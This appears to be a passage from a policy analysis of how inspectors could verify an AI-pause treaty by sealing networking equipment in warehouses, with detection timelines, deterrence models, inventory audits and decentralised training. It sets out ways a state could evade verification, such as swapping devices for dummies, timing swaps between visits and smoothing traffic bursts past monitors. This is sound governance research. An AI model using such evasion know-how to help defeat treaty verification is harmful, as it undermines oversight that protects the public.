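Training time depends on how much computation the violator wants to use. If each of the 65,536 accelerators sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the cluster passes the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under 11 hours. No inspection could prevent that once the cluster is running. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 44 days. The timelines below assume a 60-day run, so the violator has a new model 70 days after the theft.

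The deadline for a response is less clear. If the other side must stop the model from being finished, it has 70 days. If it only has to avoid being overtaken, it may have longer, depending on its lead. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A leader with that lead could lose two months and still be ahead, but the follower could not accept falling two months further behind.

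### How long inspectors take to find out

Suppose inspectors visit every I months and have a probability p of detecting the loss on each visit, which depends on how many devices they sample. In the worst case, the theft happens just after they leave. They then find it at the first visit with probability p, at the second with probability p(1 − p), and so on. The average delay is:

I × [p + 2p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)² + …] = I/p

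If inspectors visit monthly and each visit has a 50% chance of detecting an earlier theft (p = 0.5), a theft just after a visit takes two months to detect on average. The average is half a month shorter if thefts happen at random times between visits, but a thief who knows the schedule will act just after a visit.

| Monitoring | Average delay | Found within 1 month | Found within 70 days |
|---|---|---|---|
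| Quarterly visits, p = 0.95 | 3.2 months | 0% | 0% |
| Monthly visits, p = 0.5 | 2 months | 50% | 75% |
| Monthly visits, p = 0.95 | just over 1 month | 95% | over 99% |
| Live alarm that works 90% of the time, plus monthly visits at p = 0.5 | about 6 days | 95% | 97.5% |

Frequent, modest inspections work better here than rare, thorough ones, and they need fewer device checks. If 5,000 transceivers are missing from the example warehouse, a monthly inspection with a detection probability of p = 0.5 takes 14 checks, or 168 a year. A quarterly inspection with p = 0.95 takes 60, or 240 a year. But inspectors also have to look at all 500 crate seals each time, so moving from quarterly to monthly inspections raises the total work from 16 to about 31 person-days a year, still under the nuclear cap of 50.

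The average for the live alarm combines the nine thieves in ten who set it off within minutes with the one who has the same two months as before. That one is also likely to be the best prepared, so p = 0.5 may be too high for the visits that follow.

These figures apply to evidence that lasts. A gap on the shelf or a dummy in a crate stays there until somebody finds it, unless the thief returns the original equipment first.

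### A window that shrinks during the agreement

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a country has before a rival's secret programme overtakes it. The model has two countries that have paused AI development, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and through diffusion (ideas that reach it from the leader).

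Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes. In the simplest version, the follower's own research closes the gap at a steady rate a, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of what remains each month. A follower that starts a distance G behind then catches up with a halted leader after:

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

In Gan's main example this takes 12 months, twice the original lag, because about 81% of the follower's initial progress came from diffusion. The leader restarts in time only if:

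the shorter of D + ℓ and R < T

D is the time to detect the violation, ℓ is the time to put a response into effect, and R is the time left before the agreed pause ends anyway.

T, the time the follower would need to catch up, shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep doubling their computing power every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more to work with, even if both countries have complied until then and the gap between their models hasn't changed. After two years, T would have fallen from 12 months to 5.74 months, and a standard of "detection within a year" that was good enough at the start would be too slow.

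The assumed growth roughly matches the recent trend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. An agreement might slow this growth. New accelerators also help a secret training run less if they arrive without a fast network, which would be a reason to send newly made switches to the warehouses too.

### Why a 32% chance could be enough to deter

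Gan assigns a payoff to each outcome to find out how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both show restraint and 1.0 if they openly race. A country that breaks out undetected gets 3.2. If its rival detects the breakout in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both countries end up in the race.

Compared with complying, cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

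Gan treats findings as random events that occur at a rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is:

1 − e^(−mw)

A detection rate of 0.0319 per month gives a 32% chance of catching a violation within a 12-month window, so a country that cheats still succeeds 68% of the time. On average, the first detection would come after 31 months, long after the follower had caught up.

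A government might reasonably want better odds than that, especially if it doubts that its rival calculates this way. For a 90% chance of timely detection, m has to be ln(10)/w, which is about six times the rate needed for deterrence:

| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Findings per month needed for 90% | Average time to a finding at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
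| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.19 | 5.2 months |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 0.22 | 4.5 months |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 0.27 | 3.7 months |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.32 | 3.1 months |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.40 | 2.5 months |

If inspectors arrive at random times, on average every I months, m is p/I. Monthly visits with p = 0.5 give a rate of 0.5, which is enough for 90% in every row. Quarterly visits give at most 0.33, which falls short by the end of the second year. A warehouse is only one part of what inspectors would have to monitor, and a finding there helps only if the cheat needs the stored equipment.

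Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. Gan sets each country's cost at 27 times the monitoring rate and its gain from cooperating instead of racing at 1.5, so neither will accept a rate above about 0.056. The rate needed for deterrence exceeds that limit after 18.9 months, and the agreement can then no longer hold voluntarily. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement hold until month 31.8, while doubling the cost would prevent it from starting. By the same arithmetic, 90% detection would be too costly from the first day unless monitoring cost less than a third of the assumed amount.

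All of these inputs are illustrative. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for how much countries value survival and control, and the results change a lot with the inputs. The relationships between inputs and results seem more useful than the dates. A shorter window requires proportionally more monitoring, and deterring a calculating opponent takes much less monitoring than catching a determined one.

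There is less time to respond when the rivals are closely matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. If the two are level, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so there is time to respond only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan finds that an agreement between equals never works at the baseline cost if a six-month lead is decisive. If it takes a 12-month lead, the agreement works for about a year.

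A leader that is overtaken may also regain its lead. In Gan's main example, the leader observes the full 36-month pause while the follower cheats, then restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The period when the follower is ahead matters if even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a country could use it to attack its rival's systems.

### Storage slows the response too

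Gan's violator starts work at once, but one that depends on stored equipment has to reinstall it first, which adds perhaps ten days. The responding country has stored its equipment too, so it is also delayed. If both sides need the same time to reinstall, the delays cancel and the window is no wider than it would be without storage.

The violator could probably reinstall its equipment faster than the responder, because it picks the date, has rehearsed, and has crews waiting. The responder may need a month. In Gan's example, each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement's life by about four months, so a government would be wise to keep its own reinstallation plans current.

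Storage also gives inspectors a chance to find physical evidence of a violation before training begins. Without storage, a violator could start a large training run by changing software in a data centre, which might never leave any physical evidence.

A government that detects cheating also might not want to respond by restarting. Gan tests a scenario in which an all-out race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader who believed that would prefer to let the follower cheat for the first six months of the pause, until safety research had made a race less dangerous. During that time, the threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Governments that fear AI enough to sign this kind of agreement may be in roughly this position, and would need another response, such as sanctions.

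### Broken seals, power cuts and excuses

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, most alarms are false. If 6,000 crates were stored in a dozen warehouses and each seal had a 1% chance a year of being broken by accident, inspectors would see about 60 accidental breaks a year, or more than one a week.

Cankaya describes the resulting dilemma for AI verification in general. A technical mismatch doesn't reveal its cause. If a cheat can plausibly blame a malfunction, getting caught has milder consequences and deterrence weakens. If the other side treats every fault as a deliberate violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to learn which false alarms are typical by testing the system beforehand, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The draft leaves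 open how to design that procedure.

Repeated failures are weaker evidence of cheating than they look. If an honest warehouse loses power once a year on average, the chance that it loses power four or more times in a given year is about 2%. With twelve such warehouses, the chance that at least one has such a year is about one in five. An inspectorate that accused a government whenever a warehouse had four power cuts in a year would therefore make a false accusation about once every five years. It would do better to treat the fourth power cut as grounds for more visits.

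Warehouses have an advantage over the computer records Cankaya mainly has in mind, because inspectors can open a crate and recount its contents. Doing this after all 60 accidents would take about 25 person-days a year.

This works only if the recount is quick. Given three weeks, an owner could bring back the stolen devices or prepare better dummies. If reinstallation takes ten days, a recount within three would still leave a week before the violator's cluster could start. The deadlines below are our own suggestion, not existing treaty practice:

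| Event | What inspectors check | Work | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident breaks one crate seal | All 200 transceivers in the crate | 0.4 person-days | 3 days |
| An accident breaks the door seal | All 500 crate seals | 2 person-days | 3 days |
| All power and sensors fail | All 500 crate seals, and one transceiver from each of 60 crates | 4 person-days | 3 days |
| A fire damages every seal in one cage | One transceiver from each of 12 crates, then all 20,000 | Half a day, then 42 person-days | 3 days, then 4 weeks |

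After the fire, inspectors can quickly check whether many of the crates hold dummies before they recount everything. If 25 of the cage's 100 crates held dummies, a random sample of 12 would include at least one over 95% of the time. The full recount can then take a month, because its purpose is to restore continuity of knowledge for future visits.

The inspectorate should probably be able to order a recount without a vote or the owner's consent. Other parties will want that power too, since they may have intelligence they don't want to share. Unlimited requests would let them harass the owner, so each party might get a small yearly quota that it can use without giving reasons.

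The parties also have to decide what happens when the owner misses the deadline. Treating every missed deadline as a breach removes the incentive to invent excuses, but it would punish a government whose warehouse is flooded or under attack. An exception for emergencies would restore that incentive. One compromise is to excuse the delay but let the other parties prepare to respond. After three days without access, for any reason, they could move their own sealed crates to their data centres while inspectors watch. This would shorten their response by several days without accusing anyone or restarting anything.

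Evidence from outside the storage site can help settle doubtful cases. Stolen switches have to be plugged in somewhere to be of use, and inspectors at data centres might find them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype traffic monitor separates training from inference using five-minute averages, so a meter that reports accurately would reveal ordinary training almost at once.

Even a meter that is working correctly would produce some false alarms. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, loading a model briefly pushed traffic over the proposed limit of 1 MB/s, and generating images came close, at about 700 KB/s. A low-communication training method cut total traffic between machines from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would make the signal harder to spot. Still, if crates went missing and traffic rose suddenly in the same week, it would be difficult to explain the two events as separate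 accidents.

### Three timelines

The table counts days from the removal and assumes that the violator needs ten days to reconnect its pods and 60 days to train. It also assumes that the other side needs three days to confirm a quiet theft, 30 to decide on a response and 20 to get its own cluster running.

| | Withdrawal, live alarm | Withdrawal, monthly visits only | Swap, monthly visits at p = 0.5 | Open breakout |
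|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 60 on average | Day 0 |
| Confirmation | Day 3 | Day 33 | Day 63 | Day 0 |
| Decision | Day 33 | Day 63 | Day 93 | Day 30 |
| Other side's cluster running | Day 53 | Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 50 |
| Violator's cluster running | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Violator's model finished | Day 70 | Day 70 | Day 70 | Day 70 |

In the withdrawal, a crew takes 25 crates and 48 switches one night and leaves the gap on the shelves unfilled. A live alarm brings a phone call within minutes and an inspector within a day or two. By then the other side knows what happened, and it has a week for diplomacy before the violator's cluster can start. If the alarm fails, inspectors will almost certainly notice the gap at their next visit, but the cluster may have been running for nearly three weeks by that point. The other side's own cluster would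 be ready only after the violator's model was finished.

A swap takes longer to find because inspectors have to happen to pick a dummy. On average they do so on day 60, and there is a one-in-eight chance that they haven't after three visits. The response then comes about six weeks too late to stop the model from being finished, which is the stricter test, but it may still be in time by Gan's test. Even with the 5.74-month window at the end of the second year, the first four monthly visits come early enough and together have a 94% chance of finding the swap.

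Fixed quarterly visits would be much less effective against a swap. The violator could finish training on day 70 and put the original transceivers back by day 75, before the inspectors arrive on day 90. It would have to get past the seals and cameras twice, but the devices would then pass every identity check. Unannounced visits at random times make this riskier for the violator. If they average one every three months with p = 0.95, the chance of catching the swap while the dummies are in place is about 54%. If they average one a month with p = 0.5, the chance is about 71%.

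In an open breakout, the state has no reason to limit itself to 25 crates. It can connect the pods first, start training by day ten, and install the rest of the network over the following weeks. Detection and confirmation take no time, so the other side spends 30 of its 50 days deciding how to respond. A government that wanted to leave the agreement legally would give notice first. Finke recommends a four-month notice period, based on the fastest data-centre construction to date. That is also far longer than reinstallation should take, so it would give the other parties time to prepare, provided the seals stay on until the notice period ends.

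The parties could agree in advance that if a state ignores the notice period and cuts the seals, everyone else may retrieve their own equipment immediately. Their clusters would then be ready around day 20 instead of day 50, only ten days after the violator's. The rule should apply only when the owner has announced the removal or inspectors have confirmed it in person. Applying it to a camera alarm or a broken seal alone would be dangerous, because a single false alarm could lead every party to resume training.

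## What could seals and cameras at declared warehouses miss?

Seals and cameras would miss any equipment that a violator never put in the warehouse, even if they worked perfectly for years, because inspectors can only seal what the owner shows them. The 5,000 transceivers that would link 512 pods weigh about half a tonne, so a state could drive them away in a van before the first inspection.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the problem of incomplete declarations. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA inspectors took samples whose composition did not fit a single batch and concluded that the declaration was incomplete, but they never established how much plutonium it omitted. A transceiver carries no comparable trace of the others made alongside it, so inspectors would depend much more on paperwork.

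### Building the first inventory

Inspectors could compare the owner's declaration with four other kinds of record:

| Record | What inspectors learn from it | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Who bought each device | The buyer resold it or was a front |
| Factory output | How many devices exist | The state controls the factory and edits its books |
| Port counts in data centres | How many devices the network needs | Some ports are empty or use copper, and spares sit on shelves |
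| Purchase audits | Whether invoices and devices match | Cash sales and second-hand equipment leave no invoice |

Sales records are not enough because they can name a false end user, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme. Inspectors can also check a factory's books against its purchases of parts, such as the signal-processing chips in most fast transceivers. Only a few companies make these chips.

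Inspectors have to count ports before anyone removes the equipment. They can walk through a working data centre, count its optical links and calculate roughly how many transceivers should later arrive at the warehouse. The full network for 65,536 accelerators uses 393,216 transceivers if all its links are optical. If inspectors undercount by 2%, they miss about 7,900 transceivers, which is already more than the quantity of concern.

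An auditor can start from an invoice and look for the device, which tests whether the inventory is complete, or start from a device and look for its invoice, which tests whether the sales records are complete. Inspectors need both checks, because an owner with hidden stock could pass the second by producing an invoice for every device in the crates.

Suppose a country fills a dozen warehouses with 1.2 million transceivers, and inspectors reconstruct what should be there. The figures are invented:

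| Item | Transceivers |
|---|---|
| Delivered to AI data centres over five years | 1,500,000 |
| Resold abroad | −60,000 |
| Failed and scrapped | −90,000 |
| Left in place for permitted uses | −126,000 |
| Expected in the warehouses | 1,224,000 |
| Declared | 1,200,000 |
| Unexplained | 24,000 |

The gap is only 2% of the declared stock, but it is almost five times the quantity of concern. Ordinary failures could explain it: if 7.6% of the transceivers failed over those five years instead of 6%, nothing is missing. An owner could also hide a real gap by reporting 24,000 failures that did not happen.

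More records of the same quality would not help much. Inspectors need a baseline accurate to about 0.4% to bring the error below 5,000. If each record is wrong by about 2% and the errors are independent, inspectors would have to average 23 records to reach that accuracy.

Matching individual serial numbers works better than comparing totals. The makers supply a list of every transceiver they sold, inspectors cross off the ones they see at intake, and the owner has to account for each of the rest. Inspectors can then check a random sample of the owner's explanations. If the owner says that 114,000 transceivers failed, but 5,000 of those are really in a hidden store, checking 67 gives about a 95% chance of picking at least one false claim. Sampling works only if there is evidence to check, such as the dead module or the maker's record of a warranty return. Owners will often say truthfully that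 they threw a module away, but nobody can verify that, so the parties could require operators to keep failed modules from the day negotiations begin.

Some owners will want to hide equipment for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites reports of smuggled shipments into China worth several billion dollars, or at least tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. A company that bought smuggled hardware might not declare it, even if its government wanted a complete inventory. An amnesty for anything declared by a deadline would remove that motive. Epoch's totals for China exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a national inventory would also miss it unless the host countries joined the agreement.

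### What Plan A assumes

The most detailed public estimates of how much hardware a state could hide are for accelerators. They come from *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the team expects to locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and chipmakers' customer records lead to the rest. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a colleague's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. A reader's comment under *Additional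 research for Plan A* quotes an 80% confidence range of 0.1% to 1.4% for that estimate. The range assumes that the diversion starts a year before the deal and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of it. The 1.5% of chips left unlocated in the blog's figure is just above the top of that range, so it may be deliberately cautious.

Even these small percentages represent many chips. The same comment puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 23 times the number of accelerators in the example cluster. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that if the amount inspectors are trying to rule out stays the same, they have to account for a larger percentage of the total as the world builds more chips.

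Plan A only partly covers networking equipment. It proposes physically removing the back-end network, the fast links that carry gradients between racks. But the tracking estimates are for chips, and so are the registration rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Under those rules, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. An inspectorate would have to write similar rules for switches and transceivers.

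Transceivers would probably also be harder to track than AI chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, while telephone companies and ordinary cloud providers buy large numbers of fast transceivers for purposes unrelated to AI. An error rate that is tolerable for chips could also be far too high for networking equipment. A state that hides 1.5% of its accelerators can train with 1.5% of its computing power, and the Plan A team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But 5,000 transceivers, about 1.3% of those in a full network for 65,536 accelerators, could connect every pod in the cluster.

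### Equipment bought after the count

Even a perfect first inventory goes out of date when a factory ships its next batch. An order for enough equipment to connect the pods would look normal coming from a cloud provider, so storage needs to be paired with sales monitoring. A reporting threshold would have to apply to the combined purchases of related buyers, because 50 shell companies could otherwise each order 100 transceivers without attracting attention.

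Making sellers do this work has some precedent. According to Astral Codex Ten, US rules introduced in January 2026 require AI chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on their customers and to show that those customers check their own customers. The parties could extend similar checks to the fastest switches and transceivers, though this would inconvenience buyers with no interest in AI.

### Training over slow links

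A cheater could also train without touching the stored equipment, using whatever slow connections the agreement permits. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run with published results, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model of the same name on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly half the limit in the draft treaty. The largest known run of any kind, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, or about 1,000 times as many.

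Covenant-72B works reasonably well for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. INTELLECT-1, an earlier and smaller decentralised model, scored 32.7%. But Llama 2 dates from 2023. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), Covenant-72B would have been pleasing in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now.

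The gap in computation between decentralised and frontier training runs may close. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts they will do so this decade, mainly because volunteers and start-ups can't gather enough chips. It considers the bandwidth problem solvable.

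That is a problem for a storage scheme, because a government that has stored its networking equipment still has its accelerators. Covenant-72B used about 20 participants with eight accelerators each, according to Import AI. The example cluster has about 400 times as many accelerators, already grouped into pods with fast internal links. So the thousandfold gap between decentralised and frontier training is weak evidence of what a cheating government could do.

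The first of two remaining technical obstacles is that when many copies of a model train separately and only occasionally combine what they have learned, the result is worse than if they had stayed in step. Epoch reports that going from one copy to eight worsens the result as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, using 512 pods would be like cutting the computation by a factor of about 3.4 (1.5 cubed), and the 60-day run from the earlier timelines would take about 200 days. This estimate extrapolates well beyond what anyone has tested.

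Bandwidth is the other obstacle. In Covenant-72B, each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then sent an update compressed by a factor of more than 146. The table applies this method to the Llama 3.1 405B example, with pods of 128 accelerators and the 1 Mb/s limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed. Llama's gradients were already half the size of those in Covenant's comparison, so compression shrinks them by a factor of only 73.

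| Method | Average traffic out of each pod | How far above the 1 Mb/s limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients after every step | 131 GB/s | about 1,000,000 times |
| Covenant's compression, every 30 steps | 60 MB/s | about 480 times |
| The same compression, every 500 steps | 3.6 MB/s | about 29 times |

The last row is speculative. Epoch cites experiments in which copies trained alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, but warns that researchers have not tested many of these techniques together or at scale. If the combination worked, it would cut traffic by more than the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. Their limit would still make training impractically slow, but by a much smaller margin.

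The table also leaves out incoming traffic. Each of Covenant's participants downloaded everyone else's updates, which is manageable with 20 participants but much harder with 512. *SPICE* (2026), a paper from November, addresses this with a method in which each copy exchanges fewer of its parameters with more neighbours. Under tight communication limits, this worked better than sending more to fewer neighbours, and the paper reports that it limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

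How much storing the equipment restricts training depends on the links left in place. If those links are strictly limited to 1 Mb/s, withholding the fast network still blocks ordinary large-scale pretraining. If they run at internet speed, withholding it mostly makes training more expensive. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that ordinary internet connections raise the cost of a large run about threefold. A scheme that removed the switches but left Clymer's 100 MB/s cables in place would be close to the internet-speed case.

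Storing networking equipment hinders reinforcement learning even less, because the machines that generate answers for the model to learn from can use a slightly outdated copy of it instead of waiting for each update. Epoch's example is INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped train a 32-billion-parameter model, and generating answers took four times as much computation as updating the model.

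Seals and cameras at a warehouse would not detect any of this, so inspectors would have to catch it at the data centre. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small test, the monitor still detected training with 500 steps between exchanges, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, far above normal inference traffic. A cheat could try to smooth out the bursts, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that better methods may eventually stay below the limits. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical argument against governing AI through hardware, and warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs by physical means.

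### Looking at the whole state

The IAEA learned in 1991 that inspecting declared sites was not enough. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency was checking its declared material. The agency has since put much more effort into assessing each state as a whole.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a paper for the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI, describes how analysts compare what a state reports with what inspectors find and with other information, such as news, trade data and tips from other governments. They draw a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. To go undetected, a false declaration has to agree with evidence that the state doesn't control.

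Much of the outside information comes through a database called the Open Source Information System. Software searches for chosen keywords in news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media, and adds new items twice a day. It tags each by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the items.

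Krawec examined 24 IAEA tools and discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | Proposed AI version | Feasibility now |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of model releases, research, patents and hardware shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more than the rules require, such as incident reports and whether they took part in outside audits | Medium |
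| Physical Inventory Listing | Confidential reports of all the hardware in use at a data centre | Low |

The hardware reports matter most for storage, because Krawec's list includes networking equipment. They rate low because no international body has the power to demand them. The reports would also cover only hardware "in use", so a storage agreement would have to add spares, failed devices and anything in transit. Researchers could start the public database without anyone's permission, before any agreement exists.

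Suppose customs data show that a regional telephone company imported 6,000 fast transceivers. The company reports a network upgrade, but analysts find no building permits, contractor announcements or faster service for its customers. This doesn't prove a violation, because companies often delay projects, but it gives inspectors a reason to ask where the transceivers are.

Whole-state evaluation will be weaker for networking equipment than for nuclear material, because a transceiver leaves no trace once it is unplugged. IAEA inspectors can find microscopic traces of enriched uranium by wiping surfaces with a cloth, even long after work with it has stopped. Satellites can't find a hidden stock of networking equipment either, because it fits in an ordinary shed. They are more useful for finding the cluster that would use the stock, especially when analysts combine the images with permit records,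 as Epoch AI does.

### Why an incomplete inventory can still help

Even if a state can hide 5,000 transceivers, the agreement makes cheating more difficult. The state has to acquire, store and install the equipment and falsify records, and every step involves people who might talk. If 50 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance a year of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 39%. If hiding and installing the networking equipment brings in another 50, the chance rises to 63%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but people in the same organisation face the same threats and share loyalties. The true figures could be much lower in a country that punishes leaks harshly.

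Hidden transceivers are also easier to find once somebody plugs them in at a data centre that inspectors can visit. Suppose a country has 2,000 pods in declared data centres and a cheat links 512 of them together. Inspectors who check 11 pods at random have about a 96% chance of picking at least one linked pod. They don't need to know what the pod was computing, because the link itself breaks the rules. In an ordinary data centre, where every pod has fast connections, finding a link wouldn't indicate cheating.

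Inspecting declared data centres doesn't work if the accelerators are hidden along with the networking equipment, or if staff can unplug the cables before inspectors reach the room. To prevent the unplugging, visits would have to be unannounced, or cameras would have to watch where cables leave each pod. Cheaters who avoid declared data centres altogether have to hide the accelerators, their power supply and their cooling, which is much harder than hiding a van full of transceivers.

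An incomplete inventory could do harm if governments treated it as complete. They might cut back on intelligence work or data-centre inspections because the warehouse reports looked clean, and a state that had hidden equipment would then be less likely to be caught than before the agreement. More generally, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says that a badly run slowdown can leave the world worse off, though its author thinks even a simple one is probably better than none. The author estimates a chance of about 20% that a secret project will overtake the deal, or be on track to, in the first ten years, and cites a colleague's estimate of about 50% that the deal will break down or degrade seriously.

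A gap in the inventory matters less if the agreement collapses openly. The 24,000 missing transceivers in the example could link the pods of four clusters, but they are only 6% of the transceivers required for one full-speed network. A state that wanted the full network back would have to empty its warehouses, and the other parties would see that.
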